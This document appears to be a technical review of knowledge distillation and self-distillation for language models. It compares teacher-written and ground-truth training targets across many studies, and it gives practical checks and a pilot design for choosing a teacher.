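SDFT taught the model to answer 89% of the disaster questions in one paper and at most about 10% of the news questions in the other. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Disaster questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 7 billion parameters | 3, 4 and 8 billion |
| Training questions | About 100 on each of nine articles | 400 in total |
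| What the informed copy saw | The article and the answer | A short answer |
| Test questions | New questions on the same articles | The training questions in their original wording |
| Model tested | The best on validation questions | The last |

Model size can't explain the gap, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned the least from SDFT. Tuning probably can't either, because Zhu and colleagues tried five or six learning rates for SDFT on the news questions and even the best gave only a small improvement. Testing the last model instead of the best one is a disadvantage, but it is very unlikely to account for 80 points.

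The implementations should use the same direction of KL divergence. The code that Shenfeld and colleagues released computed reverse KL, which would have seriously hurt results on news, but Zhu and colleagues knew of the problem and switched to forward KL.

That leaves the training data and what the copy could see. An article lets the copy correct many different statements the student might make about an event, while a short answer helps only where the student is about to state that one fact. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the disaster questions. The student scored 89% when the copy's prompt contained both the article and the answer, 75% when it contained only the article, and lower still when it contained only the answer.

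The number of questions about each event probably mattered too. With about 100 questions on one earthquake, the same places and figures recur, so the student has many chances to write them and have them scored. In the news experiment, each fact appeared in one question and the students went through the data four times.

This is a particular problem when an answer is several tokens long. Suppose the answer to a news question is "Port Ellery", an invented place, and the student writes "Paris". In place of "Paris", the informed copy favours "Port", so training makes "Port" more likely. But the student isn't trained to follow "Port" with "Ellery" until it writes "Port" itself, and it has only four attempts. SFT and GCD train the student on both words every time.

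GCD's success on the same news questions supports this explanation. It also used an informed copy that was given only the short answer, so the copy must have been able to provide useful targets when the text was right. The comparison is imperfect because repeating an answer from the prompt is easier than judging a different text. A more direct test would be to rerun SDFT with the news articles in the copy's prompt.

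### Correct answers that harm reasoning

A large gap between the informed copy and the student is generally a good sign, but it doesn't guarantee that the student will improve. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. Putting the full solution in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 98%, shortened its answers from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and reduced its use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" from 182.5 per answer to 8.8.

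A model that already has the solution has no reason to hesitate or look for mistakes. The student won't have the solution when it is tested, so it still needs to do both.

Kim and colleagues then used SFT to train the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without the solution in view. The table gives its accuracy on two tests.

| Training set | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | MATH-500 |
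|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Correct answers written without the solution | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 65.5 |

Training on the targets in the last row did enormous damage, even though every target was correct and came from the student's own weights. This is a serious problem for methods that have a model rewrite reference solutions in its own words, because the rewritten reasoning can still depend on knowing the answer in advance.

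Letting the student write the text did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues also tested SDPO, a close relative of SDFT in which the informed copy sees feedback or a correct solution. When the copy saw full solutions, SDPO lowered the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%. Removing the exploratory part of the solution from the copy's prompt reduced the damage, but the model still did worse than before training. On chemistry questions, though, SDPO raised accuracy quickly and shortened the answers. Kim and colleagues argue that confident reasoning works when training covers a narrow range of problems and the test is similar, but fails on harder or less familiar ones.

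Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found losses in all five reasoning models that they trained on mathematics with full solutions in the copy's prompt. The losses ranged from 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points, averaged over three competitions. They also separated the effect of seeing the solution from the effect of having a teacher at all, using Qwen3-1.7B as the student:

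| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0 |
| A copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8 |

The larger teacher helped only when it was not given the answer. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher with the answer gave the student's word "but" a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student had. Penalties like this make the student less likely to reconsider its work, and the trained models used fewer words that signal checking or doubt. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this caused the loss of accuracy.

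Showing the copy only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution. The harm appeared mainly when models had room for very long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as or better than the untrained ones.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Olmo's improvement on medical questions, because the references there contained no reasoning, which is the milder condition, and the test questions resembled the training questions. A developer who wants better medical answers may be satisfied with that result, but should test the model on long, unfamiliar problems before assuming its reasoning is intact.

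Self-distillation can also make a model's answers less varied. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports that trained models do well on a single attempt but gain less from further attempts. Robert and Qader cite a case in which single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Shenfeld and colleagues found no such loss with SDFT, whose students beat both the untrained model and the SFT model at every number of attempts up to 128. This may be because SDFT's demonstrations came from outside the model, while those in the diversity experiments were the model's own correct answers, which tend to repeat what it already does most often.

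### Forgetting over a series of tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on their three skills in turn. The model kept its earlier skills when trained with SDFT, but with SFT they deteriorated as soon as the task changed. They attribute the difference to SDFT's use of the student's own text for training.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got a very different result with SDPO, which also trains on the student's own text. Their model learned mathematics, science, tool use and coding in that order. After the first stage, its score on competition mathematics had risen from 32.7 to 56.4, compared with 44.7 for a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards whole answers for being correct. After all four stages, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4, and its tool-use score was 9.9, down from 48.9 before any training.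 The GRPO model learned more slowly but finished above its starting point in every category.

Training on the student's own text is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues found that SDPO moved the model's weights further than GRPO. The copy that sees the answer scores every token, so the student learns its formatting and phrasing habits along with correct content. If the copy also learns from the student, it can reinforce those habits.

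How fast the copy changes strongly affects this loop. When the copy moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model collapsed after the third task and scored close to zero. In a separate mathematics test, updating the copy only once every ten steps, by about the same total amount, raised the average over five benchmarks from 65.3 to 71.8. A copy that never changes avoids the loop, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that it produced weaker students because it fell behind what the students had learned.

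Khamis and colleagues tried to limit the drift directly. In their version of SDFT, the student initially moves only part of the way towards the informed copy, and a penalty discourages it from straying far from the original model. This version beat ordinary SDFT in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.7 points. It also kept 73% of the scores on older abilities from falling by more than half a point, compared with 52% for the best alternative. But when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on tool use and then on science, its tool-use score fell 2.0 points after the switch, almost as much as the 2.1 points with ordinary SDFT.

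## Teachers that fail the training problems but still help

Most of the experiments so far evaluate a teacher by whether its answers are right, which makes sense when the student trains on those answers. In on-policy distillation from a separate teacher, the student trains on its own attempts instead. The teacher scores each token by the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, as the answer-conditioned copies in the previous section did, but it is given only the question and the student's text. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

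A teacher can give useful scores on a problem it can't solve. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. A student that gets each step right 90% of the time solves about 4% of these problems, and a teacher that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 21%. The teacher fails almost four problems in five, but it is half as likely as the student to make a mistake at each step.

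### Training on problems the teacher failed

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, tested whether a teacher needs to solve the training problems. They paired each of two small students with two teachers. One teacher was a larger model trained with the same recipe as the student. The other had received extra reinforcement learning in mathematics.

For each pair of teachers, the researchers collected 7,000 mathematics problems that both had solved and 7,000 that both had failed. They then trained the student with each teacher on each set. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics competitions.

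| Student (score before training) | Teacher | Trained on failed problems | Trained on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (25.5) | JustRL-1.5B, extra reinforcement learning | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| | R1-Distill-7B, same recipe | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (13.0) | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math, extra reinforcement learning | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B, same recipe | 14.2 | 13.2 |

The teachers with extra reinforcement learning helped on both sets, while the larger same-recipe teachers hardly helped on either. Whether the teacher had solved the problems made almost no difference. JustRL-1.5B, which is the first student after more reinforcement learning, taught much better than a model almost five times its size.

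"Failed" here means that one sampled attempt gave a wrong answer, so the failed set includes problems that the teachers could sometimes solve. The experiment shows that the teacher's success on these particular problems didn't matter, but general skill still might, because the successful teachers may have been better at choosing individual steps.

### Where a solution could branch

Yang and colleagues propose that the student improves because it learns when to keep more than one continuation likely. At most positions in a solution, one continuation is nearly certain. At a few, the text could reasonably go several ways, such as continuing a calculation or trying a new assumption. A model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is high at these points.

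The researchers measured how closely the student's and teacher's entropies correlated across all the tokens of the student's text. In successful runs, the correlation rose along with the student's accuracy. In failed runs, it started high and soon levelled off, which suggests that the student had little left to learn from that teacher about where to branch.

An experiment tested whether this pattern causes the gains by giving one teacher the entropies of another. At each position, the experiment sharpened or flattened the first teacher's probabilities until their entropy matched the second's, without changing how the first teacher ranked the tokens. For example, if the first teacher gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, matching a less certain teacher might change these to 0.7 and 0.3.

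A student normally learns nothing from an exact copy of itself, because every score is zero. But training R1-Distill-1.5B on its own probabilities, adjusted to have the entropies of JustRL-1.5B, raised its average by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 points when JustRL-1.5B itself was the teacher. Giving a successful teacher the entropies of an unsuccessful one preserved most, but not all, of the gain. The teacher's uncertainty and its choice of tokens therefore both affect how much the student improves.

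The correlation before training also predicted which teachers would help. Across ten student–teacher pairs, lower starting correlations matched larger gains almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.98), while the teacher's accuracy on the competitions had no overall relationship with the gain (−0.01). However, accuracy did correctly rank the Qwen student's five teachers by gain. The entropy measure also can't be sufficient by itself. The teachers tested here were all competent at mathematics, but a model that produced nonsense might also have a very low correlation with the student.

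### Useful scores before the answer

A teacher may not need to finish the problem, because most of its useful scores come early in an attempt. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) stopped each student attempt at 10% of the maximum length, or about 1,500 tokens. With JustRL as the teacher, R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 53.3% on three competitions, compared with 54.8% when the teacher scored complete attempts. A second student scored slightly higher with the short attempts (74.1% compared with 73.0%). For both students, training on short attempts took less than a fifth of the time.

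The researchers also trained students on the teacher's scores for one part of the attempt at a time. Scores for the early and middle parts helped most, and scores for the late parts could leave the student worse than before training. As an attempt gets longer, it drifts further from what the teacher would write, which probably makes the teacher's scores less reliable.

The quality of the teacher still matters. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the roles and had the weaker R1-Distill teach the stronger JustRL, the student's accuracy fell towards its teacher's. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem and proposes that the student learn from the difference between a better and a worse version of the weak model, rather than copy that model.

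### Does the teacher's knowledge matter at all?

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, offer a more sceptical explanation. They looked at the scores teachers gave to the tokens of the student's final answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen teacher gave negative scores to 20.4% of correct answers and positive scores to 40.8% of incorrect ones. The largest teacher (235 billion parameters) gave negative scores to nearly everything, including 97.8% of correct answers.

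These errors had little effect on training. Qwen3-1.7B improved about equally whether it trained on all its attempts, only those with wrongly signed scores, or only those without them. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. Training on these scores matched ordinary distillation on AIME 2024. Giving the same tokens a fixed positive score made the student's output degenerate into nonsense.

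On this view, the student improves mainly because training makes its own unlikely choices even less likely, so it doesn't matter whether the teacher is correct. The evidence on scoring errors is weaker than the fixed-score result, because it covers only the final answer and the teacher may have judged the reasoning better.

But it doesn't explain why some teachers help and others don't. Qwen3-8B barely helped the same student in the experiments on solved and failed problems. One possibility, which neither paper tests, is that a teacher trained with the same recipe as the student agrees with most of the student's unlikely choices and so does little to discourage them.

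### A stronger teacher that taught worse

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a student with no post-training. The two strongest teachers, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters further trained with GRPO, averaged 50.2% and 65.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks. The student averaged 28.1% after training with the weaker teacher and 26.7% with the stronger.

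To explain this, the researchers introduced a measure called informativeness. They averaged the teacher's token scores over each of the student's attempts, then compared correct attempts with incorrect ones:

`informativeness = average score of correct attempts − average score of incorrect attempts`

If correct attempts average −0.10 and incorrect ones −0.30, informativeness is +0.20. The teacher assigns both kinds of attempt lower probability than the student does, but training discourages the incorrect ones more. If the averages are swapped, informativeness is −0.20 and training favours the student's incorrect attempts.

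Informativeness stayed negative for the 4-billion-parameter GRPO teacher. It was near zero for the two ordinary Qwen teachers, and their student improved quickly and then stopped improving. The 1.7-billion-parameter GRPO teacher produced the best student, and its informativeness started negative and later became positive. A developer who measured informativeness only at the start could have rejected the best teacher. The measure also requires reference answers to identify the correct attempts.

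The evidence that the stronger teacher was worse is fairly weak. The gap between the two teachers' students was 3.6 points with one method for limiting extreme scores, but only half a point (28.6% against 28.1%) with the other. The paper also describes the stronger teacher's student as staying near 2% on AIME 2025, but its results table gives 13.5% for the same method. When the student was the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, the stronger teacher gave better results on three of four competitions, although one of those leads was only 0.1 points.

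Wang and colleagues also found that students could improve their scores without reasoning better. A wrong attempt that scores −100 over 500 tokens averages −0.2 per token, and adding 1,500 filler tokens that each score zero raises the average to −0.05. Average scores rose as accuracy fell, both for students that learned to write longer and longer attempts and for those that learned to stop after a safe opening sentence.

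### Comparing the teacher's guidance with the ideal

Informativeness gives one number for many attempts. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, instead measured whether the teacher's guidance would help at each token. They took a point in the student's text, tried different next tokens, and had the student finish the answer many times from each. This estimates how often each token leads to success. The ideal change to a token's raw score is then:

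`ideal change = student's probability × (success after this token − average success)`

Suppose the student chooses between "so", with probability 0.6, and "but", with probability 0.4. It succeeds 20% of the time after "so" and 70% of the time after "but", for an average of 40%. The ideal change is −0.12 for "so" and +0.12 for "but". A teacher that assigns "but" a higher probability than the student does will move the student in the right direction, even if the teacher could not finish the problem itself.

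The researchers compared this ideal with the teacher's guidance using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. They tested Qwen students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on yes/no reading questions and general-knowledge questions. Some teachers were larger models, and others were copies of the student with worked examples in their prompts.

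On the reading questions, the average similarity was about 0.03, with a standard deviation of more than 0.8. The guidance was therefore right only slightly more often than wrong. It could still produce a good student if the errors cancel over millions of tokens, but Armandpour and colleagues did not train any students to test this.

The teacher's guidance was more useful on attempts the student got wrong. For the larger student on the reading questions, similarity averaged 0.058 on incorrect attempts and 0.001 on correct ones. A correct attempt leaves little to improve, so many of the teacher's corrections to it are probably about style.

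This seems to conflict with the losses in *Correcting or Continuing?*, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute to the teacher helping the student continue its mistakes. But the results varied widely. Three runs of one method changed the AIME 2024 score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, and two of the other trained students each solved one more problem than before on AIME 2025.

Incorrect attempts can't be the whole explanation. The problems that both teachers failed in the first experiment must also have been hard for their weaker students, yet training on them worked. The choice of teacher may matter more. The teacher in *Correcting or Continuing?* was an ordinary Qwen3 model, the kind that barely helped in the first experiment. But an ordinary Qwen2.5 teacher helped a weaker student on easier problems, so a student can sometimes learn from a teacher that shares its training recipe.

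### Following the teacher only when it helps

Even a better teacher can recommend a step that the student can't follow up. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, illustrate this with a choice between a safe route and a difficult one. In one version of their example, the probabilities are:

| | Chooses the difficult route | Succeeds on the difficult route | Succeeds on the safe route | Succeeds overall |
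|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| Teacher | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the student moves a tenth of the way towards the teacher, it chooses the difficult route 18% of the time and succeeds on it 18% of the time. Its overall success rate falls from 82% to 77%. Copying the teacher completely would raise it to 90%, but training moves in small steps, and a small student may never get that far.

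Their method, advantage-based on-policy distillation (AOPD), weights each of the teacher's choices by its advantage, which is the student's chance of success after making that choice minus its chance if it carries on as usual. Here the difficult route has an advantage of 10% − 82%, or −72 points, so training discourages it even though the teacher prefers it. Once the student becomes good enough at the difficult route, the advantage turns positive. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training, a sufficiently small update of this kind can't lower the student's expected success.

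Measuring the advantages directly would require many extra attempts, so AOPD estimates them from attempts the student has already made. If an attempt succeeds, training reinforces its tokens, especially those the teacher also favours, and discourages the teacher's alternatives. If it fails, training does the opposite. The method therefore needs a way to check final answers.

The researchers also tested how often the teacher's choices help. In 512 attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, they found the token where the student's and teacher's predictions differed most, replaced it with the teacher's most likely token, and let the student finish. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Some answers would probably have changed after any substitution, so these figures overstate how often the teacher's choice itself helped or hurt.

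Another 2026 paper, *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?*, looked at problems that the student solved and the teacher did not. Letting the teacher intervene reduced accuracy from 31.2% to 18.8%, but with only 16 attempts, this is a difference of about two correct answers.

The next table compares training methods for Qwen3-1.7B. The teachers were Qwen models with 4 billion parameters for mathematics (the first three columns) and 8 billion for coding (the last two).

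| Method | Open-Thoughts | AIME 2024 | HMMT | HumanEval | MultiPL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.6 | 14.7 | 5.8 | 68.3 | 31.4 |
| SFT | 68.0 | 23.3 | 12.6 | 69.5 | 31.0 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 22.3 | 10.6 | 71.8 | 31.1 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation (forward KL) | 73.2 | 32.1 | 16.0 | 71.3 | 33.3 |
| AOPD | 78.4 | 35.0 | 15.8 | 74.4 | 32.5 |

AOPD did better than ordinary distillation on three of the five tests and slightly worse on the other two. It made a much larger difference when the teacher was a copy of the student with the solution in its prompt. Ordinary distillation from that copy raised the AIME 2024 score to only 15.6%, while AOPD raised it to 35.0%. However, AOPD lowered a 4-billion-parameter student's score on a 50-question biology test from 36% to 32%.

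Other methods decide how far to trust the teacher on each problem. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts the teacher's influence according to how well its scores agree with the correctness of the student's attempts. In the AllSpark Team's *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), the teacher attempts each problem three times, and the student learns from the teacher's scores only if at least two attempts are right. Otherwise, the student trains with GRPO.

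This method beat ordinary distillation in all six settings, with students of 4 and 35 billion parameters in mathematics, coding and instruction following. This result is the best evidence here for using teacher accuracy as a guide. It is consistent with the finding that teachers can help on problems they fail, because the method replaces the teacher's scores with a reward based on correct answers. When such a reward is available, it may be more useful than guidance from a teacher that fails the problem.

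### What is missing from the comparison with ground truth

None of these experiments clearly compares a scoring teacher with SFT on ground truth. The SFT row in the table above comes closest, but Sabbaghi and colleagues don't state whether its targets were reference solutions or text written by the teacher. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, training on reference solutions lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, but that run trained only a small addition to a frozen student, so it wasn't ordinary SFT.

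Several of the successful teachers had also been trained using ground truth, through GRPO, which rewarded them for correct answers. Distillation then passed some of what they had learned to the students. A developer without such a teacher would need reference answers, or another reliable reward, to train one the same way.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from students with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which may already have had most of the knowledge they needed. Wang and colleagues found that the base model, without distillation, nearly matched its distilled versions when each had up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. This suggests that distillation mainly made existing solutions easier to reach. A teacher that lacks a new fact can't help in a comparable way, because its scores will favour whatever wrong answer it would give.

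## How to choose the targets for a task

The table sets the seven cases side by side. Teacher accuracy is by final answer unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Teacher accuracy | Kind of error | Form of the ground truth | Did the student already have the skill? | Targets that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for parsing and tagging | 60–88 (F1) | Mostly scattered | 50 gold examples | No | Teacher labels |
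| Weak model supervising a stronger one | Varied; 65–67% in one later test | Partly systematic | Labels | Largely, from pretraining | Gold labels |
| GPT-4's solutions against human ones | 92% on school mathematics, 83% on algebra | Few errors | Full human solutions | Partly | Teacher solutions |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 0% | Often slips in sound reasoning | Human solutions, but none for Countdown | Partly; hardly at all on Countdown | Model solutions, right or wrong, over most human ones; right answers by far on Countdown |
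| A model's own solutions, checked against known answers | 19–50% before checking | Lucky guesses on multiple choice | Human solutions | Partly | Checked solutions in mathematics; human solutions on five-option questions |
| Copy of the student with the answer in view | 100% on tool use; about 60% for some small copies | Fails to use the answer, or misjudges mistaken text | Reference answers, sometimes with articles | Partly for skills, not for new facts | Mixed on skills; on new facts, SDFT when the copy saw articles as well as answers, SFT on gold answers when it saw only short answers |
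| Teacher scoring attempts at problems it failed | 0%, from one attempt each | Wrong answers, perhaps with better single steps | Final answers, used only to sort problems | Partly | Teachers with extra reinforcement learning; no clean test against gold |

Teacher-written text worked better than ground truth mainly where the student already had much of the knowledge and the targets showed it a mostly sound method. Ground truth mattered most where the targets had to supply content that the teacher lacked. On new facts, SDFT beat SFT when the informed copy could read whole articles along with the gold answers, but did much worse when it saw only short answers. In weak-to-strong training, gold labels worked better even though the student had the skill, because a yes/no label shows no working and a wrong one therefore contains nothing useful. Parsing is an exception because the student lacked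 the skill and the teacher's labels still worked better than ground truth. There were only 50 gold examples, too few to learn from, and the teacher's mistakes were scattered.

### Why no accuracy threshold follows

The evidence doesn't support a fixed cut-off, such as using teacher targets only when the teacher's accuracy is above 70%, because the same accuracy can mean very different things.

If a teacher is 55% accurate on yes/no questions and its mistakes are random, a developer would need about 100 of its labels to match one gold label. With ten categories and the same accuracy, the right label would be eleven times as common as any other, so a student could learn the correct rule much more easily. Final-answer accuracy is an even weaker guide to the value of worked solutions. Two of the training sets that Chandra and colleagues tested contained no right answers, yet training on them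 led to MATH scores of 19% and 8%.

The choice also depends on how much ground truth the developer has. The same teacher may be the best source of targets for a developer with 50 gold examples and a poor one for a developer with 5,000.

Accuracy isn't a dependable way to rank teachers either. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compared nine teachers that wrote training answers for Qwen2.5 students of three sizes, on three mathematics datasets. More accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), however, the strongest of three reasoning models did produce the best student.

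### Five checks before training

A developer can learn a lot before training anything, using a few hundred gold examples that neither model has trained on.

1. Measure the teacher's accuracy. The estimate is rougher than it looks. If the teacher gets 110 of 200 questions right, its accuracy is 55%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 62%. For yes/no labels, that range includes both a usable teacher and one that is worse than a coin. Narrowing it to three points either way takes about 1,050 examples.
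2. Check whether the errors are systematic. Sort the wrong answers by type of question, and put the same questions to the teacher several times. Suppose 20 of the 200 questions involve percentages and the teacher gets 16 of those wrong. Random mistakes at a 45% rate would do that only about once in 650 times. A wrong answer that comes back on most attempts is another warning, since more data from the same teacher won't remove it. For worked solutions, read 20 or so failures to see whether they are slips or nonsense.
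3. Run the untrained student on the same questions. If it already matches the teacher, the teacher's answers may add little and their style may do harm. If it scores near zero, the targets have to supply the content, so their correctness matters more.
4. See whether the ground truth includes reasoning. A developer can train on full solutions directly or rewrite them. Bare answers suit a task whose output is just an answer. For a model that needs to reason, they are usually more useful for checking solutions, because training on them can teach it to skip its working.
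5. Measure the perplexity of each candidate target under the student. A high value is a warning that the student may have to change a lot to fit the text. A low value is no evidence that the text is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that if a certain common type of language model predicts any one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that has very low perplexity and that the same model gets wrong.

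### Whether training helps at all

The comparison with the untrained student is easy to skip. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) re-examined an earlier study that had compared students only after training. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on worked solutions to MATH problems. After adding the untrained models to the comparison, the paper found that training had lowered performance in most configurations, across five mathematics tests.

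The data included only problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved, so wrong answers weren't the cause. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning overwrote reasoning skills the students already had. A remedy from earlier work had seemed to help here, but mostly because its settings gave the student fewer updates.

They also suggest a quick test in which the teacher and the student get the same few worked examples in their prompts and their scores are compared. They picked 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. Training helped in most configurations, but it had limited or negative effects on four of the 15 tasks with one pair of teachers and on five with the other. A large gap therefore makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

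When training does help and the teachers differ a lot in accuracy, Kajitsuka and colleagues advise using the more accurate one. It seems to help mainly because more of its solutions pass the answer check. On the two tasks where the more accurate teacher was clearly the better choice, it supplied 1.3 to 1.9 times as many training examples. Each result comes from a single run and about 100 test questions, so 1.3 is only a rough guide.

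### Choosing between teachers

When several teachers are available, training a student on each takes a lot of compute. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called GRACE, which uses the student's gradients on a small sample of a teacher's text to predict how well the student will learn from that teacher.

The teacher first answers 512 training questions four times each. For every answer, the method computes the student's gradient, which describes how training on that answer would change the weights, and compresses it to 512 numbers. It then splits the questions into ten groups and compares each group's gradients with the directions that are common in the other nine:

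`score of one answer = Σ_j (gradient along direction j)² / (share of the other groups' gradients along direction j)`

GRACE is the average of this score over all the answers, and lower is better. For example, 90% of the other groups' gradients might lie along one direction and 10% along another. An answer with a gradient of size 1 in the common direction then scores 1/0.9, or about 1.1, while an answer with a gradient of the same size in the rare direction scores 1/0.1, or 10. The full method adds a small constant so that no share is zero. A teacher gets a low score if its answers require small changes and those changes are similar across answers.

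With 15 teachers and a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on GSM8K, GRACE had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the trained students' accuracy, compared with 0.44 for the student's initial loss on the teacher's text and only 0.11 for the teacher's own accuracy. The most accurate teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, produced a student that scored 44.5%, 7.7 points below the best student. The teacher selected using GRACE produced a student within 0.3 points of the best. On MATH, with a larger student, the gap to the best was 3.9 points for the teacher selected using GRACE and 5.9 for the most accurate teacher.

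This seems to conflict with the advice to prefer the more accurate teacher. Filtering may explain the discrepancy, since Panigrahi and colleagues trained on every answer, right or wrong, but they also report that filtering made little difference to their results. A reasonable compromise is to drop teachers that are much less accurate and use GRACE to choose among the rest.

GRACE needs no reference answers, so it doesn't directly check whether an answer is right. Repetition can make a teacher's score misleadingly good, as it can with perplexity. Nearly all the tests were in mathematics. Every candidate was a language model, so the tests don't show whether GRACE can rank a teacher's solutions against human ones.

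*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes another way to choose a teacher, using a score that needs only 200 sample solutions from each candidate. When used to choose among six candidates, the score led to students that did almost as well as those trained by the best teachers. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) doesn't need full solutions. Each teacher rephrases the problems, and the developer picks the teacher whose wording gives the student the lowest loss. This measures how familiar the wording is to the student, so it can't detect a teacher that writes fluently but gets the answers wrong.

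For a teacher that scores the student's own text, the best predictor so far is the entropy correlation, which Yang and colleagues measured on 1,000 attempts before training. Choosing the teacher by accuracy instead would have left one of their two students 7.5 points lower and made no difference to the other. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because it comes from only ten pairings.

### When more gold data catches up

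The value of any teacher also depends on how much ground-truth data is available. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* for pretraining, where a model learns to predict ordinary text and the ground truth is the next token. Their students and teachers had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens.

With a modest budget of text or computation, students learned more efficiently from a teacher's probabilities than from the text. Training directly on the text always caught up eventually, though it took a larger budget for larger students. If the developer had to train a teacher just for one student, direct training was better from the start. Direct training can catch up because, under the fitted law, even a student with unlimited capacity and data only matches its teacher's loss. This limit resembles the floor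 in the toy calculation for labels.

These laws don't establish how many gold answers a developer should buy for fine-tuning, because they describe models trained from scratch and measure a teacher by its loss on general text rather than its accuracy on a task. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. Distillation beat SFT when there were fewer than 80,000 examples. Its lead was up to five points at 10,000 examples and shrank as the data grew. At 150,000 examples, SFT was ahead for Llama-3.1-8B. This resembles the pattern in the laws, but the 80,000 figure is specific to those models and datasets.

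### A pilot with five arms

The checks narrow the options, and a small trial can then compare what is left. It needs five arms, or versions of the student:

- the student with no training
- the student trained on ground truth
- the student trained on the teacher's raw output
- the student trained on teacher output that matches the reference answers
- the student trained on ground truth that a model has rewritten in its own words, with the answers checked again

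The trained arms should have equal numbers of examples. If a 55%-accurate teacher attempts each of 1,000 questions once, the filtered arm has about 550 examples, mostly from the easier questions. Training every arm on those 550 questions shows which kind of target works better for them, but not any advantage that gold answers have on the other 450. A second comparison can draw each arm's 550 examples from all the data available to that arm.

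Each arm should also get the same amount of computation. The simplest way is to give each arm the same number of updates and record how many tokens it trained on, because a worked solution can be many times as long as a bare answer. If the token counts differ a lot, rerunning the arm that had fewer tokens with more passes can show whether the extra training changes the result.

Each arm also needs its own learning-rate search. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) retuned SFT baselines from four earlier papers and raised their scores by 1.3 to 6.9 points. Keeping only successful teacher outputs then raised scores by a further 7.0, 4.4 and 0.6 points in three cases and lowered them by 0.8 in the fourth. The searches should be the same size. In one comparison, *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the best of 15 self-distillation runs with only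 seven SFT runs. The best of 15 runs will tend to look better than the best of seven, even if the methods are equally good.

Every student should be scored on gold answers, because scoring against the teacher's labels would reward a student for copying the teacher's mistakes. The test set also has to be large enough to separate the students. If two students answer 500 questions and exactly one of them is right on 100 of those, a gap of less than about four percentage points between them could be chance. Results also vary between training runs, so close comparisons need repeated runs.

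The next step is to test abilities outside the task. When Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on human explanations for common-sense questions, its score on those questions rose by about three points, but its GSM8K score fell from 35.0% to 13.2%. Training on GPT-4's explanations instead raised the GSM8K score to 37.9%. Common-sense scores improved modestly in both cases, so a developer who tested only common sense would have missed the drop in GSM8K.

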